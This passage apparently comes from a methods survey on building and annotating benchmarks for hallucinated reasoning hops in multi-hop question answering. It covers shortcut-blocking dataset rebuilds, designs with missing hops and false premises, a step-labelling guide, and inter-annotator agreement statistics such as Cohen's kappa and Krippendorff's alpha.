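Suppose a model correctly answers a three-hop item and a two-hop item. It then fails the three-hop item after two of the three removals (0.667) and the two-hop item after one of the two (0.5). The BNR is the average of these shares, 58%. Pooling all five removals would give 60%, because the longer item would carry more weight.

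Tao and colleagues calculated BNR for five existing datasets with three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). They used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other datasets. FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors are earlier attempts to block shortcuts by adding false chains to the passages. The figures are percentages averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, background removed | Accuracy, one hop removed |
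|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The "background removed" column is a control. A model might fail after a deletion simply because the text now has a gap, so the researchers also deleted a similar amount of text that no hop needs. This barely changed accuracy on four of the datasets and lowered it by about four points on FalseCoTQA. The losses in the "one hop removed" column therefore come mostly from the missing evidence. The control does not match the position of the deleted text.

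These BNRs are even lower than they look. The last hop's passage normally contains the answer, so removing it should make the model fail even if the other hops are unnecessary. That alone would give a BNR of 50% for two-hop questions, 33% for three-hop questions and 25% for four-hop questions. The 790 MuSiQue questions include 430, 244 and 116 of these lengths, so the expected average is about 41%. The measured BNR is only 27.4%, so the models must often have recovered the answer without that passage, either from memory or from elsewhere in the text. It would help to report BNR separately for the last hop and the earlier ones.

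Some of the recovery may be lucky guesses, since the prompt told the models to give only the answer, which discouraged abstaining.

### How REALHOP rebuilds the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions to remove the bypasses. They first replaced the entities in the question, the supporting facts and the answer with invented ones, so that a model could not recall the answer. The replacement can also serve as a contamination test. In their running example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. They kept the original passages as background and inserted the new facts as extra sentences.

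They also split some facts across two sentences. For example, one sentence says that the manuscript *Winter Letters* has entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another says that entry E7 lists Harbor Museum as the venue. A reader needs both to work out that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*.

The last change added complete competing paths. Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at Harbor Museum, and Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. A model can no longer answer by finding the only museum in the text and must distinguish a son from a nephew. Each competing path uses a relation that resembles the required one but doesn't satisfy it, then leads to a different final answer. "Strict" paths depart from the question at the hop under test and match it everywhere else, while "flexible" paths may depart at a later hop. Every hop must have at least one complete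 strict path.

The researchers used automated checks and a model-based review to choose which items to keep, and they fixed the dataset before running any deletion tests. Keeping only the items that models failed after a deletion would have guaranteed a high BNR.

On the rebuilt questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with all the evidence was between 68.5% and 83.5%, so the questions were harder, but models still answered most of them correctly. The two BNRs come from different sets of correctly answered items, but the gain was still 67 to 70 points when the comparison included only questions that a model got right in both versions. In the control on the rebuilt questions, 90% to 93% of correct answers stayed correct when background text was removed, while only about 6% stayed correct when a hop was removed.

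To find out which change did the work, Tao and colleagues tested partial versions on the 73 questions left after the seven defective ones were gone:

| Version | Accuracy, all evidence | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| New entities and rewritten chain | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Same, with flexible competing paths | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Same, with strict competing paths | 87.9% | 86.8% |
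| Same, with both | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Inventing new names more than doubled BNR and barely reduced accuracy, but models still answered correctly after about four in ten removals. Adding competing paths closed most of the remaining gap. With a small budget, new names and one competing path per hop would probably provide most of the benefit.

The method also worked on other material. On 81 questions from FRAMES, a set of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, it raised BNR from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%. The third version has 216 questions set in long documents, some of more than 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three models had BNRs of 96.5% to 98.1% on these questions. The scores of sixteen models were within 13.9 points of each other on the source questions but spanned 59.2 points on the rebuilt questions in the same multiple-choice format. In the open-ended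 version, Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.6% over three runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had ranked first on the source questions, ranked twelfth with 29.5%.

Two human annotators read a sample of 100 rebuilt MuSiQue items and judged whether the evidence supported the answer and whether each competing path failed to support it. They agreed on 95, and a third annotator accepted the five disputed items, leaving two errors. In both, a pronoun in an inserted sentence referred to the wrong person. The same procedure found no errors in a sample of 50 long-document items. These results are good, but two errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate as high as 7%.

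BNR measures whether a right answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used that hop internally. It also depends on the model, and most of the figures come from one run per condition. Deleting a MuSiQue passage removes everything in it, sometimes including part of a competing path, so the lure may disappear along with the evidence. The invented names and inserted sentences also make the text less natural than what a user would normally supply.

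### Giving the model an opening to invent

A question that needs every hop gives a capable model little reason to hallucinate if all the facts are there. The builders therefore have to create openings, and competing paths are one kind. The repaired Corran Bridge item could have one for each hop:

| Gold fact | Competing fact | Answer it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Halden Works built the Corran Bridge | Lorne Ironworks repaired it; Ida Marsh, born in 1859, founded Lorne Ironworks | 1859 |
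| Mira Oste founded Halden Works | Edda Renn, born in 1866, managed it | 1866 |
| Oste was born in 1871 | Oste began her apprenticeship in 1888 | 1888 |

The revised item includes a year other than 1871, which fixes the fault in the original. Models do choose such lures. When a model got a rebuilt MuSiQue question wrong with all the evidence present, its answer exactly matched the end of a planned competing path between 64% and 70% of the time. Not all of those errors are hallucinations, and a grader needs the model's written steps to tell which are. A model that writes "Edda Renn founded Halden Works" has hallucinated a hop, but one that answers "1866, when the manager was born" has misread the question.

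Removing a hop gives the model a more direct opportunity to hallucinate. If the builders delete the passage that names Oste as the founder, the right response is to abstain, since nothing else in the text links her to Halden Works. The table compares how a correctness test and a hallucination label would treat four possible responses.

| Response without the founder passage | Final answer | Hallucinated hop? |
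|---|---|---|
| The passages don't name the founder | Counts as a failure | No |
| Edda Renn founded Halden Works; 1866 | Counts as a failure | Yes |
| Jon Pell founded Halden Works; 1868 | Counts as a failure | Yes |
| Mira Oste founded Halden Works; 1871 | Counts as correct | Yes |

Like any answer check, BNR treats the abstention the same as the two answers that name the wrong founder. In the last response, the model guessed the missing link correctly, but no passage supports the guess, so it is still a hallucination under reference faithfulness.

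This use of deletion is a design inference that Tao and colleagues did not test. Their models returned short answers without reasoning, and their judge marked only whether the answers were correct, so we cannot tell from the results how many failures were abstentions and how many were inventions. There is some evidence that inventions would be common. *Demystifying deep search* tested 25 models and found that they almost never declined to answer when they lacked the evidence. A deletion run in which models write out their steps would provide the missing data, and its scoring rule must give some credit for abstention.

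MuSiQue already has a version with missing hops. Trivedi and colleagues paired each question with an unanswerable twin by picking one hop and making sure its answer didn't appear in the passages. Anyone who does the same should check that the remaining text doesn't supply the missing hop another way. When Han and colleagues built their own test, they found that in 30 of 504 validation candidates, another passage mentioned the linking entity and so restored the chain.

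Deleting a passage also leaves surface cues. Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as text length and the overlap between question and passages. Given an intact set of passages and one with a missing hop, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model could learn to abstain based on these cues without following the chain. Replacing the deleted passage with an irrelevant one of similar length would hide some of them.

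Substitution hides the edit better. If the third passage says that Anna Kell was born in 1871, and the second still names Oste as the founder, the chain is broken but the text is the same length. The classifier scored only 57% on substitutions. But a language model can detect an out-of-place name, and a scorer that rated how predictable each passage's wording was, without following the chain, separated intact from substituted HotpotQA passages almost perfectly. Han and colleagues recommend a control in which the edit is present but the chain still works. Here, that means changing Oste to Kell in both passages, so that a model should answer 1871, and one that abstains is reacting to the edit.

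The third kind of opening is a false premise in the question itself. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 such multi-hop questions, covering seven countries and ten subjects. One asks which Iranian won the 125 kg freestyle wrestling title at the Games where Zahra Nemati first carried the flag. The first hop leads to Rio in 2016, where no Iranian won that event. One of the answer options is Hassan Yazdani, who won gold there, but in the 74 kg class.

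Shafiei and colleagues used a Claude model to extract facts from Wikipedia pages and draft questions with false premises. A reviewer chose ten questions for each country and subject, checked that each premise was actually false and not just missing from the page, and rewrote the weak questions. Other reviewers then rechecked that the premises were false. The tested models chose from three plausible names and "I do not know". Models that chose "I do not know" had to give a reason, either missing knowledge or false information in the question.

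In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29% and GPT-4o 23%. The paper reports follow-up accuracies of 23%, 26% and 25%. GPT-4o's follow-up figure is higher than its first, so these can't be shares of all 700 questions and are probably shares of the "I do not know" responses. On that reading, Claude spotted the false premise in only about one question in nine. These models are old and current ones may do much better, but the follow-up question is still a good idea because a model can choose "I do not know" without spotting the false premise.

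The dataset has no matching questions with true premises, so a model that always answered "I do not know" would get a perfect score on the first task. A benchmark should include questions with true premises and questions with false ones. For the Corran Bridge, the second passage could say that Oste founded Halden Works alone, and the question could ask when her co-founder was born. A model that names Jon Pell has invented a co-founder to fit the question. Without the word "alone", the passages would only be missing a fact, and the correct response would be that they mention no co-founder, not that she had none.

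### Where errors start and spread

Once a benchmark has a gold chain, its builders can test each hop separately. *Omanic* does this with 967 four-hop questions, each with four sub-questions and their answers. Its builders started from MuSiQue's two-hop questions, had a Claude model extend them with facts from Wikidata, and required at least one step of arithmetic or counting. Ten students spent about 300 hours reviewing 1,172 candidate questions, or about 15 minutes per question, and dropped about a sixth of them.

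One question asks which party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees a group of seven can form. The sub-answers are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. (Shaw held British as well as Irish citizenship, so even a reviewed chain can have a hop with two defensible answers.)

Three leading models of early 2026 were given the correct answers to earlier sub-questions. Without written reasoning, they got 85% to 91% of the first three sub-questions right, but only 66% to 68% of the fourth. Written reasoning raised this to 92% to 96% for the first three and 78% to 80% for the fourth.

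When the models had to use their own earlier answers instead, the error rate on the fourth step was 33.0% without written reasoning, 4.7 points higher than when they were given correct answers. So errors did spread along the chain, but most of the errors at the last step remained even when all the earlier answers were correct. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of combining several facts. Another reason may be that builders tend to put harder questions last. Finding a party founded 35 years before 1968 is harder than naming the author of *Candida*, wherever it comes in the chain.

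*Omanic* also describes a "knowledge floor", below which written reasoning doesn't help. Written reasoning raised accuracy on the full questions by 21.9 points when a model could answer all four sub-questions separately, but the gain disappeared when the model got three of them wrong. Reasoning helped models combine facts they had, but it didn't supply the ones they lacked. A model might be expected to invent links most often when it lacks those facts. *Omanic* can't confirm that it does, because a wrong choice among four options may be a guess, an arithmetic slip or a false belief.

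A hallucination benchmark can use the same two kinds of run and ask for written steps in both. In one run of the Corran Bridge item, the model would be told that Halden Works built the bridge and asked for the company's founder. In the other, it would have to identify the company first. If it wrongly names Pell in both runs, the error starts at the founder hop. If it names the wrong founder only when it also picks the wrong company, the error has spread from the first hop, and annotators should mark it as inherited.

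## How people label the reasoning steps

After models answer the questions, people read the responses and decide which steps the models invented. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in unusual detail, and most of its procedure is worth copying. Six annotators labelled the 2,598 responses that two Qwen models and one small Mistral model gave to 866 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

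### From raw output to label

Before anyone read a response, two screeners checked 1,300 candidate questions against their passages and reference answers. They rejected a question if it was ambiguous, if the passages did not support exactly one answer, or if the reference answer differed from the one the passages supported. After a third screener settled the disputes, 434 questions failed, including 345 of the 600 from MuSiQue. That is a far higher failure rate than the seven in 80 that Tao and colleagues found, probably because these screeners rejected every question whose passages left a link unstated.

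The prompt told the models to write numbered steps and then a final answer. A program treated each line as one step, so the annotators never had to argue about where a step began. If a model writes free prose instead, someone should split it before the labelling starts. The sentence "Halden Works, founded by Jon Pell, built the Corran Bridge" contains two hops and needs two labels. (Chu and colleagues kept such lines whole and marked the entire line as unsound if any part of it was.)

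The annotators then judged the steps, seeing only the question, the passages and the steps themselves. They saw the model's final answer when they had to decide whether the steps led to it, and the reference answer last. This order matters for the Pell response, because an annotator who knows that 1871 is right may be inclined to forgive the wrong founder. The annotators for *StepGap* could see the final answer while they labelled the steps, which is riskier.

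Chu and colleagues also hid the models' names and shuffled the order of the tasks. They never gave an annotator two responses to the same question. Someone who had just read the sound chain would notice Jon Pell by comparing the two, without checking the passages.

For each unsound step, annotators chose a reason from a short list. Recording the reason takes a few seconds and lets other researchers recount the labels under a different definition. Of the 936 steps finally judged unsound, 391 stated an unsupported fact, 196 drew an invalid inference, and 100 contained an error of calculation, comparison or the like. The other 249 made false statements about the passages, such as that they lacked the answer. Only the 391 clearly fit the definition of a hallucinated hop, so reporting all 936 as hallucinations would more than double the figure.

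### A short labelling guide

This guide turns the definition of a hallucinated hop into instructions for items with passages.

> Read the question and all the passages. You will not see the model's name, its final answer or the gold chain until you have labelled every step. Give each step the first label that fits, in the following order. A step is **no claim** if it states no specific fact, or says that the model does not know or that the passages do not say. It is **supported** if the passages support everything in it. Note the passage number, and use general knowledge only to understand the wording, not to supply a missing fact. A step is **outside-dependent** if the passages support it only when combined with an outside fact, for which you must cite a source. A detail that comes entirely from outside does not qualify. A step is **inherited** if it repeats an earlier false detail and the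 passages would support it if that detail were corrected. It is a **bad inference** if it draws a wrong conclusion that a reader could correct from the passages, such as the wrong century for a birth year. It is **hallucinated** if it gives any other specific detail, even one you believe is true. Treat a guess ("possibly Jon Pell") as a claim if a later step uses it. Give your reason for each label in one line. If no label fits, choose the nearest and write "guide unclear". Do not ask another annotator. When you have labelled every step, open the gold chain, match the steps to its hops, and mark any other step as off-chain.

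Applied to the four Corran Bridge responses, the guide gives these labels:

| Response | Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | All three steps | Supported | Passages 1, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong founder, right year | Halden Works built the bridge | Supported | Passage 1 |
| | Jon Pell founded Halden Works | Hallucinated | Passage 2 names Mira Oste |
| | Pell was born in 1871 | Inherited | Passage 3 gives 1871 for Oste |
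| Wrong founder, wrong year | Halden Works built the bridge | Supported | Passage 1 |
| | Jon Pell founded Halden Works | Hallucinated | Passage 2 names Mira Oste |
| | Pell was born in 1868 | Hallucinated | 1868 is wrong for Oste too |
| Abstention | The model cannot tell who founded the company | No claim | Passage 2 names her, but the model invents nothing |

That makes three hallucinated steps. Under their own rules, Chu and colleagues would count five unsound steps. They judge each claim together with its subject, so "Pell was born in 1871" is unsound, and they count the abstention as a false statement about the passages.

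The rule about guesses is a compromise between two others. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for hallucination detectors, the annotators counted a wrong response as an ordinary error if the model expressed uncertainty. That rule seems easy to apply, since the two annotators agreed almost perfectly on all 17 models. But under it, a model could avoid being marked for hallucination by writing "possibly" before every name. Chu and colleagues instead judged a hedged statement by what it asserted in context, which is stricter but relies more on the annotator's judgment. The compromise is to ask whether a later step uses the guess, which annotators can check.

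### Why annotators have to work apart

Developers can't ask everyone who might use a guide to label the same material, so they infer the reliability of their labels from the agreement between a few people who worked separately. Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised Krippendorff's alpha, sets out the conditions for that inference. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note for users of a text-analysis program, requires that:

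- the annotators get identical written instructions, and nothing else
- they do not communicate about the task
- their qualifications are common enough that someone else could take their place
- the sample is large and varied enough to represent the whole of the material

Breaking these conditions usually raises agreement. Suppose one annotator labels "Pell was born in 1871" as hallucinated and another labels it as inherited. If they discuss it and settle on "inherited", they agree completely, but the agreement figure would reflect their conversation, which nobody else can repeat. The guide is as unclear as before, and a third person working from it could still choose either label.

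*KG-o1* (2025) measures agreement between annotators before they discuss their disagreements. Two graduate students separately checked 387 multi-hop questions and disagreed on 26. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.795. They then reviewed the disputed questions together and approved nine of them. If they had calculated kappa after reaching a consensus on every question, it would have been 1, the maximum, regardless of the quality of the criteria.

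Training can have the same effect if nobody writes it down. An instructor who explains in conversation how to treat Pell's birth year has added a rule that later annotators will not see. Krippendorff accepts training only if others can reproduce it. He also warns against choosing annotators who are close acquaintances or have a stake in the result. Both are usually true of a benchmark's developers, so they should not be the only annotators.

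For *StepGap*, two annotators spent 30 minutes discussing 20 steps that were not part of the test, and the paper includes the rules they settled on. This was a sensible way to train them, but they still often disagreed about one type of gap, where the evidence concerned the right entity without establishing the claim. Kappa was only 0.43 for this type, compared with 0.704 on whether a step had a gap in its evidence at all. The training had concentrated on a boundary that has this type on one side.

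Readers often can't tell whether a project met Krippendorff's conditions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. Papers described how they recruited annotators in 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training in only 18.7% and released their guidelines in 34.1%. Papers that used people to evaluate model outputs reported less than papers that used them to build datasets. Some tasks must have had training or guidelines that the papers didn't mention or release. The percentages are approximate because a language model extracted the information from the papers. It matched the researchers' final labels about as well as two people matched each other.

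### Three versions of one error scheme

Most first drafts of a labeling guide fail, and *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* describes the failures better than most papers do. The researchers drew 240 questions from the same three datasets that Chu and colleagues used. Six models answered each question: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The team annotated all 1,440 outputs and kept 1,080 for analysis, after removing those for questions whose passages lacked the answer. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so we can learn little about current models from their error rates, but the history of the labels remains much more useful.

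The first version had four labels: effective, underthinking, overthinking and faulty. Annotators could not tell a concise chain from an underthought one, and they used "faulty" for anything that did not fit the other labels. They also struggled to say where a chain had gone wrong, because nobody had defined a hop.

The second version had ten categories, based on whether the model took too many or too few hops, whether the hops were correct, and whether the answer was correct. This was more systematic, but the categories overlapped. A chain that began with a hallucinated hop might fit the category for irrelevant or invented early hops, the one for short and partly wrong chains, or the one for misread questions.

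For the third version, the researchers defined a hop as a step that takes evidence from a new document, so a second mention of the same entity no longer counted. They reduced the categories to seven and made long-windedness a separate yes-or-no label. The examples here use the repaired Corran Bridge item, with its competing facts.

| Final category | Corran Bridge example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | The sound chain |
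| Right number of hops, some wrong | The model names Jon Pell as the founder |
| Too few hops, all correct | The model stops at Halden Works |
| Too few hops, some wrong | The model writes that Lorne Ironworks built the bridge, and stops |
| Extra hops after the chain | After giving 1871, the model looks up who repaired the bridge |
| Extra hops before or within the chain | The model finds Ida Marsh's birth year before turning to Halden Works |
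| Misread question | The model looks for the year in which the bridge opened |

Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa both rose substantially over the three versions of the scheme. The paper shows the values only in a chart, so it is hard to say how good the final scheme was in absolute terms.

A hallucination benchmark could not use these categories as they stand, because extra hops within the chain go in the same category whether they are true but irrelevant or made up by the model. The scheme is better suited to the researchers' question of how chains go off course.

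Their main finding was that taking too many hops was the most persistent error across models and datasets, and that it got worse with longer questions. On four-hop MuSiQue questions, irrelevant hops came before or among the required ones in 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains and 73% of those from the smallest Qwen model. The smallest Llama model's share of fully correct chains fell from 53% with two hops to 16% with three and 9% with four. Wrong answers were more common when the extra hops came early in a chain than when they came at the end. The paper treats this overthinking as a cause of wrong answers, but a hard question could easily cause both.

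The researchers also gave their guide to a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, which first listed the hops and then chose a category. It was about 20 times faster than people, who needed around four minutes for a MuSiQue response. How often it chose the same category as the human annotators depended on the dataset and on which model had written the response:

| Dataset | Lowest match | Highest match |
|---|---|---|
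| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 73.5% | 92.6% |
| HotpotQA | 65.3% | 76.0% |
| MuSiQue | 46.6% | 78.3% |

For most models, around 80% of the outputs on 2WikiMultiHopQA were fully correct, so a judge that labeled every output "all correct" would have matched people about 80% of the time. The judge's results on that dataset look good, but its MuSiQue results are more informative, and they are not good enough for it to replace human annotators.

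### Testing a revised guide on fresh items

Agreement can rise from one version of a guide to the next without the guide improving, because the annotators have had more practice and may remember the cases that caused trouble. If a dispute over "Pell was born in 1871" leads to the rule on inherited errors, both annotators will label that step correctly next time, whether or not they understand the rule. Krippendorff asks for instructions written without reference to the texts that annotators will apply them to. A guide revised around its pilot items no longer meets that standard for those items.

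Now suppose a model writes that Lorne Ironworks built the bridge, that Ida Marsh founded Lorne Ironworks, and that Marsh was born in 1859. The first step is hallucinated, since Lorne Ironworks only repaired the bridge. The other two are supported, because the passages state both facts about Marsh. This chain tests annotators, since anyone who learned from the Pell case to label every step after a false one as inherited will mislabel the last two steps.

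So the developers need a supply of outputs that nobody has discussed. They can use one batch to train annotators and revise the guide as many times as necessary, then freeze the guide and measure agreement on a new batch. If agreement is poor and they revise the guide again, the new batch becomes training material too, and they need another one to measure agreement.

### How many annotators and how many responses

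Each response needs at least two annotators, and Krippendorff warns that two may not be enough. If the same two people label every response, nobody can tell whether they agree because the guide works or because they happen to think alike. Chu and colleagues handled this well by having six annotators label in changing pairs. Each response still needed only two labels, but the agreement figure covered more people.

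The number of doubly labelled units depends on how rare the rarest label is and how high agreement has to be. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives Krippendorff's recommendation, which he bases on a formula by Bloch and Kraemer:

$$N = m z^2\left(\frac{(1+\alpha_{\min})(3-\alpha_{\min})}{4\,p_c(1-p_c)(1-\alpha_{\min})}-\alpha_{\min}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of annotators, $\alpha_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable alpha and $p_c$ is the share of units with the label in question. The value of $z$ depends on how much risk the developers accept of passing unreliable labels, and is about 1.645 for a 5% risk. With two annotators and four equally common labels, the formula gives the 139 units that ATLAS.ti lists for an alpha of 0.8, and the 81 it lists for 0.667. Hallucinated steps are usually rarer than one in four, which raises the number quickly:

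| Share of units with the label | Units needed for alpha 0.667 | Units needed for alpha 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 103 |
| 25% | 81 | 139 |
| 10% | 172 | 293 |
| 5% | 329 | 560 |

In Chu and colleagues' data, about 10% of the steps were unsound, so a similar project would need around 293 doubly labelled steps. That is about 60 responses at nearly five steps each, but the project would need more than this because steps in the same response are not independent. For example, an annotator who misreads the second passage may mislabel several steps in a row. Responses to the same question also resemble each other. When Valjakka and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their agreement figure, they resampled whole questions and kept the three models' answers to each question together.

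A safer plan is to count responses instead of steps and have two annotators each label about 300. Valjakka and colleagues had a second annotator label 300 answers, drawn from all three of their datasets and all three models. At four minutes a response, two annotators would need 40 hours in total. Most projects can spare that much time, and labelling everything twice, as Chu and colleagues did, would take far longer.

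The sample also has to include uncommon kinds of item. Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) sampled by group for *VAKRA*, a benchmark in which models answer multi-hop questions by calling software tools. They sorted 62 subject areas into 12 groups and drew five questions from each group for each of two kinds of task. Three annotators then scored the quality of all 120 questions. The sampling method is good, but 60 questions per task is few, and the paper reports agreement only as percentages (77% and 90%), without correcting for chance. Multi-hop chains should be grouped by number of hops and model as well as by subject.

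### When annotators need to be experts

Another advantage of judging support instead of truth is that any careful reader can label the Corran Bridge responses. Annotators need expertise when the passages are technical enough that a lay reader could miss a contradiction, as with a court ruling or a clinical guideline, or when an item has no passages and they must judge whether a claim is true.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers in four domains, used one expert per domain to label the answers, then had reviewers check the labels. Kappa between experts and reviewers was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type. This decline is plausible because finer distinctions are harder to make. All three values may overstate agreement, because a reviewer who is checking an expert's label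 will probably disagree less often than one who labels from scratch.

If a project has only one expert per domain, it also has nobody who can replace the medical expert, for example, and no independent evidence that the medical labels are right. Having two experts separately label a shared sample would provide some evidence.

### Settling disagreements

After calculating agreement between the independent labels, the developers still need one label per step to score models. They usually settle disagreements by adjudication, in which another person reads the disputed case and decides. In Chu and colleagues' project, 823 of the 2,598 responses (31.7%) went to a seventh annotator, who worked through the same stages in the same order. The share is high mainly because one disputed step sent the whole response to adjudication. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 95.1% of individual steps,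 but on only 89.9% of responses when a response counted as unsound if any of its steps was unsound.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues had their annotators discuss each disagreement and brought in a third person only if they could not settle it. Discussion catches simple oversights with little effort, but an annotator may win an argument through confidence or seniority rather than evidence.

Majority voting avoids depending on one adjudicator. Chen and colleagues began with two labels per sample, added two more if those differed, and added another two if fewer than three of the four agreed. For the later part of their data, they collected three labels per sample and removed several weak annotators, whom they identified with the Dawid–Skene model. This model estimates each annotator's error rate from everyone's labels. It works well against carelessness, but it can also penalise an annotator who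 reads more closely than the rest.

Voting has the same weakness with individual steps. If two annotators miss the error in "Jon Pell founded Halden Works" and a third notices that the second passage names Mira Oste as the founder, the third is outvoted despite being right. When the passages can settle a question, an adjudicator who has to cite the relevant sentence is likely to do better than a vote. Voting makes more sense when there are many annotators and the developers can't check their individual work.

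Whichever method they use, the developers should keep every original label and the reason for it. Artstein, in a chapter on annotator agreement, argues for using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme, because one overall figure can hide differences between annotators and between kinds of item. For example, if nearly all the disputes concern outside-dependent steps, the guide needs a better rule for them, but if they all involve the same annotator, the guide may not need changing.

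## Calculating agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators who label the same steps separately is raw agreement, the share of steps to which both gave the same label. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows this with an example that also applies to hallucination. Suppose 95% of steps are sound, and two annotators each mark a random 5% of steps as hallucinated without reading anything. Both will choose "sound" for 90.25% of steps and "hallucinated" for 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%, slightly more than two annotators who read every passage and agreed on 90%.

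Raw agreement also depends on the number of labels. Two people choosing at random among equally likely labels agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Raw agreement from a two-label guide is therefore not comparable with that from a six-label guide, and most projects also report a coefficient that corrects for chance.

### Cohen's kappa

Let $A_o$ be the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The most that annotators can achieve beyond chance is $1-A_e$, and what they did achieve is $A_o-A_e$. Cohen's kappa is the second quantity as a share of the first:

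$$\kappa=\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement equals chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

The two invented sets below have 200 steps each. To keep the arithmetic short, every step is either hallucinated or sound.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators mark "hallucinated" | 80 | 10 |
| Both mark "sound" | 100 | 170 |
| Only annotator A marks "hallucinated" | 10 | 10 |
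| Only annotator B marks "hallucinated" | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |

In the balanced set, each annotator marks 90 of the 200 steps as hallucinated, a share of 0.45. If their choices were unrelated, both would mark a given step as hallucinated with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, and both would mark it as sound with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.505, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.80.

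In the skewed set, each annotator marks only 20 steps as hallucinated, a share of 0.10. Expected agreement is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Counting disagreements makes the gap between 0.80 and 0.44 easier to understand. The annotators disagree on 20 steps in each set. If their choices were unrelated, they would have disagreed on 99 steps in the balanced set but only 36 in the skewed set, because two people who nearly always write "sound" seldom differ. The 20 actual disagreements are therefore about a fifth of the chance figure in the balanced set and more than half of it in the skewed set. The flagged steps show the same pattern. Both annotators flagged 80 of the 100 steps that at least one of them flagged in the balanced set, but only 10 of 30 in the skewed set.

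### Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label shares. Scott's pi, which is older, uses the same formula but pools the two annotators' labels and applies one set of shares to both. When the two annotators have the same label shares, as in both sets above, the coefficients are identical.

They separate when one annotator flags more than the other. If all 20 disagreements in the skewed set ran the same way, so that A flagged 30 steps and B flagged 10, pi would stay at 0.44 while kappa rose to 0.46. The annotators would have become less alike and kappa would have gone up. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, give a larger case with 65% raw agreement, in which kappa goes from 0.29 to 0.36 as the disagreements become one-sided and pi stays at 0.28. (The paper prints somewhat different values, but these follow from its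 tables.)

Di Eugenio and Glass still prefer Cohen's version when the same few people label everything, partly because calculating each annotator's label shares separately reveals systematic differences that developers can use to fix the guide. Krippendorff and others reject it as a measure of reliability because they consider a difference in how often annotators use a label to be unreliability, which should not raise the score. For benchmark labels, Krippendorff's side seems right, and developers can still look for one-sided disagreements in the table of counts.

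Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two annotators. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, since it pools everyone's labels. It calculates the share of annotator pairs who agree on each step, then averages those shares over all steps. Each step needs the same number of labels, but they can come from different people, which suits the changing pairs of annotators in Chu and colleagues' project. Cohen's kappa would not fit that design because "annotator A" would be a different person from one response to the next.

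### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the calculation for two annotators and two labels, which takes only a few counts. Pool all the labels, so that 200 steps with two labels each give $n=400$. Count how many of these are "hallucinated" ($n_h$) and how many are "sound" ($n_s$), and let $d$ be the number of steps on which the annotators disagree. Then

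$$\alpha=1-(n-1)\frac{d}{n_h\,n_s}$$

The balanced set has 180 "hallucinated" labels and 220 "sound" ones, so alpha is 1 − 399 × 20 / (180 × 220) = 0.80. The skewed set has 40 and 360, so alpha is 1 − 399 × 20 / (40 × 360) = 0.45.

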